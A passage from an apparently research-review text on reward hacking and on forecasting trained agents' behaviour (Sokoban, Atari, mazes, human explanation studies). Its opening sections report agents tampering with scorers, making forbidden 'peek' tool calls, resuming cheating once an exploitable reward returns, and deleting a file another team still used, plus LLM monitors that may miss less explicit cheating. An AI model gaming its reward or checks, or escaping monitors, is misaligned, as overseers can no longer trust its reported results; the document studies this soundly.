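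We can't tell from such a rate what rule a model has learned. A model that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first may have learned a narrow response to one cue, and the second a weak general tendency. Gray Swan's definition also covers several kinds of behaviour, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which could be a learned shortcut or carelessness.

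An exploit rate also reflects both a model's ability to find exploits and its tendency to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the two. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of a new set of exploits when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Beigi and colleagues found that their model largely stopped cheating when they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, but it could still explain how to exploit the incomplete ones. It quickly resumed cheating when the old reward returned.

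The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read through agents' reasoning and actions and flag cheating. It treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If two models cheat equally often but the cheating is less explicit in one model's reasoning, such a monitor could flag that model less often.

The rates also depend heavily on circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents worked on tasks and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again,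 compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A single cheating rate for any of these models would therefore reflect the situation as much as the policy.

Testing a model on a different task can show how general its learned rule is. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where it could "peek" by making a forbidden tool call. They then tested it on chess puzzles, which it had never trained on. The original model had peeked in 30% of the chess episodes and solved 26% honestly. After the Countdown training, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The model had evidently learned something closer to "peek whenever possible" than to a rule specific to arithmetic. When the researchers instead penalised an internal representation of forbidden calls during the Countdown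 training, peeking in chess fell to 0.4% or less, and the models solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly.

A shortcut can also spread to actions that earn no reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent in a multiplayer game that earned a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent in certain phases. Late in training it sent more and more duplicate messages, a sensible response to that reward, but it also began to fill its diary with duplicate entries, which earned nothing. Two features of a sparse autoencoder revealed the pattern, and a keyword search confirmed it. A rule such as "repeat what you have just written" would explain both habits, whereas "send more messages" would explain only the first.

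## Forecasting what a trained agent will do

A cheating rate measures how often a model has taken shortcuts, but a user can't tell from it whether the model will take one on the next task. Researchers have tested several ways of making such forecasts, mostly with agents that play games. Some researchers predict an agent's behaviour from its internal activity or its training history. Others explain the agent to people and ask them to predict what it will do.

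How hard it is to forecast a trained agent's behavior depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The next action is easiest to predict, since anyone who has the policy and the agent's current observation can run the policy. To predict further ahead, the forecaster needs to know what the agent will observe next, which the policy doesn't specify. Errors also build up with every further move.

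The outcome of an episode can be easier to predict than the moves leading to it. An agent that solves 99% of Sokoban levels will probably solve the next one, whatever route it takes. But if success and failure are about equally common, the outcome may depend on a single move. Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hardest to predict, because forecasters usually learn from records of past behaviour, and there are none for conditions the agent has never faced. Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the maze-solving mouse would reach the cheese, but only after observing it in thousands of mazes where the cheese was in unusual places.

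### Plans and simulations in Sokoban

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban and tried to predict their next five actions. Two plan explicitly. MuZero searches through possible futures with a learned model of the game, running 100 simulations before each move, and Thinker learns how to use such a model. The third is a DRC, the network that learned to plan without being given a model. The fourth, IMPALA, has no model, and the researchers classed it as not planning.

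Each agent had its own predictor, a separate network trained on up to 50,000 recorded moves. One version of the predictor received only the current board and the agent's current action. Another also received part of the agent's internal state. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search had visited most often; for Thinker, all the lines it had simulated; for the DRC, its memory at each tick; and for IMPALA, the activations of its last convolutional layer. A prediction counted as correct only if all five of its actions were right.

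Access to the plan raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five moves were independent, per-move accuracy would have risen from 83% to 97%. The gain for Thinker was similar. MuZero's plan isn't a perfect forecast because the agent searches again before every move and may switch to a different line.

The internal states of the DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether their predictors had found plans in these states or just a more convenient description of the board. The DRC's improvement probably came partly from plans, since Taufeeque and colleagues later traced how such a network builds its routes. But IMPALA's activations also improved predictions, so better predictions alone are not evidence that an agent plans.

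The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The internal states of the DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the networks had no reason to represent the colour. The explicit planners' world models had learned to reproduce the whole picture, so their simulated boards included the blue square. A model-free agent's activations may therefore contain little information about things that people care about but the reward ignores.

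For the DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained a world model alongside each agent, let the agent play five simulated moves in it, and gave the result to the predictor. The resulting predictions were better than those based on the explicit planners' plans. Sokoban has no randomness and the agents always took their most probable action, so one run in a nearly perfect model closely matches what will happen.

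### When the simulator is wrong

Such a simulation, like SPOT's trees of possible futures, depends on an accurate simulator. Chung and colleagues made accuracy harder to achieve in three ways.

| Change | Example of an error in the simulated boards |
|---|---|
| Much smaller world model | A box passed through a wall, and the blue square was missing |
| A quarter of the agent's actions replaced by doing nothing | The player gradually faded |
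| Player displayed up to one step from its true position | The player disappeared |

A poor model generally harmed predictions of the next five actions less when they came from the explicit planners' plans than when they came from simulating the other agents. The researchers suggest that MuZero can still plan usefully with wrong predicted pictures if its model predicts rewards and values well. But an agent simulated in a poor model receives boards unlike any it saw in training, and may behave differently than in the real game. Neither approach was consistently better for predictions about the blue square.

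They trained only one agent of each kind per change and did not simulate the explicit planners, so the agents themselves may account for some of the difference. The predictors were also trained and tested on the same agent, playing under the same conditions. The test levels were new but of the usual kind, so the 87% does not indicate how well plans would predict behaviour in an altered game.

### Strong agents with weak world models

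MuZero's plan is informative because the agent uses it to choose its moves. Many other model-based agents use their world model mainly to train a policy, which then picks the actions. Their world model can be much worse than their play suggests.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia et al., 2026) examines five agents of this type. Their training alternates between playing the real game, updating the world model and improving the policy with the model's help. The researchers froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tested that policy in real Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

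| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

They repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND. The new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent.

An independent PPO agent, trained on real Pong, played inside each world model to expose its errors. In DreamerV3's model the ball vanished, in DIAMOND's the player's paddle disappeared, and in Simulus's the ball reversed direction for no reason. Yet when each agent's own policy played in its model, the game looked consistent.

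Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can be useful in training if it is accurate only for situations close to the agent's current play, because fresh experience keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend. The explanation therefore seems incomplete.

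This gap makes it risky to read an agent's intentions from its world model. DIAMOND's policy beats the real opponent by almost 20 points, but someone who saw the paddle disappear in its world model might conclude that the agent had lost track of it. It is also possible to trust the model too much. A simulation of an agent in its own model may look convincing while the agent plays as usual, then go wrong when changed conditions put the agent in situations the model never learned, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

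The test is harsh because a policy that starts from scratch visits many situations the original agent had learned to avoid, and it may learn to exploit the model's errors. A model could therefore score low and still forecast the original agent's ordinary play well. The researchers also trained each original agent only once.

In a separate comparison, giving the models extra training on the part of the picture around the ball raised the scores of new policies by 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five models, though the best still averaged only −1.0. Even with a perfect model of Pong, researchers would have to think of a test, such as freezing the simulated paddle, to find out whether a policy follows the ball or the opponent's paddle.

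### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young tried to predict how an agent would behave in unfamiliar conditions from its training history alone. They used PPO to train 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a single goal, and others had a second stage of training with a different goal. Some training mazes also contained an object that gave no reward. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including objects with one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

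No agent had learned what to do when two objects, such as a blue cross and a black ring, appeared together without its usual goal, but the agents' choices were still fairly consistent. The researchers fitted one score per object to three-quarters of an agent's choices and could then predict which object it would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Their forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value v. The probability that an agent reaches object a, rather than object b or neither, is

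P(a) = e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

The 1 represents reaching neither object. The method simulates training by adjusting the values of the goal's colour and shape until their sum approaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and colour and shape values change equally fast.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
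| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only 1 more, which is split equally between red and cross. Diamond stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would reach the diamond 51% of the time and the cross 31%, even though it was most recently trained on crosses.

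The real agents showed the same general patterns. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking, in which they learn little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

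The main difference from the simple example is that some features influence agents more than others. Shapes generally mattered more than colours. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. The method represents this with a strength for each feature, estimated at 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. It also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

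The table shows how accurately the full method and three simpler versions identified which of the two objects an agent reached more often. It again leaves out near ties, and the second column also leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

| Method | All episodes | Only episodes that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignoring the order of training | 87.1% | 78.6% |
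| No effects between features | 84.2% | 75.3% |
| Using only the last training stage | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The first stage of training clearly matters, but the order of the two stages makes little difference on average. These percentages come from the agents the researchers used to fit the method. On agents left out of the fitting, the method's prediction error (KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.153, barely above the 0.151 for the full data. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage had an error of 0.185 on agents with two, about half the 0.378 from treating all outcomes as equally likely.

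To estimate the strengths, however, Brown and Young first had to observe the behavior of many agents with unfamiliar objects. The method can therefore make predictions for an untested agent, but only about features already tested on other agents. It also needs a list of the features that might matter, which in CoinRun would have had to include "being on the right" as a possible goal. The mazes were of the usual kind, so the agents could still find their way around. A list of preferences would not have predicted a loss of ability, such as Pong agents becoming unable to play when their opponent's paddle freezes.

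### Explaining agents to people

An explanation that gives people a correct understanding of an agent should help them predict what the agent will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 people who had no background in AI. Participants watched a model-free agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack, and they predicted its choice at 14 points. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, "reward bars", both or neither. The bars split each action's Q-value into parts, such as the reward expected for damaging enemy forts and the penalty expected for damaging friendly ones.

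At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's method significantly better than those who had seen neither. But no group's predictions improved over the session. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, some people with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. At other points, when the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

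The reward bars did expose a flaw in the agent's values. The agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because its learning algorithm, SARSA, values actions as if the agent will keep making the random moves it uses to explore during training. Some of those moves hit friendly units, but the agent stopped making them once training ended. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. Noticing it helps people understand the agent's values better but may not help them predict its next move, since the agent attacked friendly units only when it had no other option.

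In a later study, explanations did help people predict the next action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled a policy for a simulated rescue team into a decision tree. They gave a language model the tests the tree used for a decision and asked it to explain the decision in plain words. The 29 participants' odds of predicting correctly were about four times as high with these explanations as without any. At that ratio, someone who was right half the time without explanations would be right about 80% of the time with them.

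The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model based on examples of the agent's behaviour. The two ratios suggest that these explanations were worse than none. Participants could not reliably spot false statements in them either. The agents also followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation would be. A policy learned from rewards may not follow any rule that simple. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) provides some evidence from learned policies. People predicted a team's tasks better when the explanation distinguished what was certain from what was not.

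Knowing an agent's goal may be more useful than knowing its next action, because the goal can also guide predictions about new situations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents to pursue one of four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify the goal from different explanations, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

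| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The most useful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, since it was the only one with negative rewards. When people saw that agent's saliency maps, their most common answer was that its goal was to eat dots. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and people who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were right only 20.8% of the time.

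People also find it hard to predict how an episode will end. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli et al., 2023), 119 students watched between half and three-quarters of a simulated lunar landing and guessed whether it would succeed. They were right about 68% of the time when the pilot was a person, but only about 59% of the time when the pilot was a reinforcement learning agent. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time.

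Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's unusual technique. The agent tended to fly outside the landing area and then slide across the ground into it, while people usually tried to steady the craft above the area first. The students didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the agent. Those who were better at landing the craft were more confident in their predictions than the others, but no more accurate.

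People in these studies never had to predict what an agent would do after a change like moving the coin in CoinRun. Researchers could test this by showing people ordinary levels with an explanation of the agent, and asking where it will go when the coin is somewhere else. The videos that worked best in Ms. Pac-Man would be little help, since ordinary levels don't reveal which goal the agent has. A feature analysis like that of Hilton and colleagues might even make the predictions worse.
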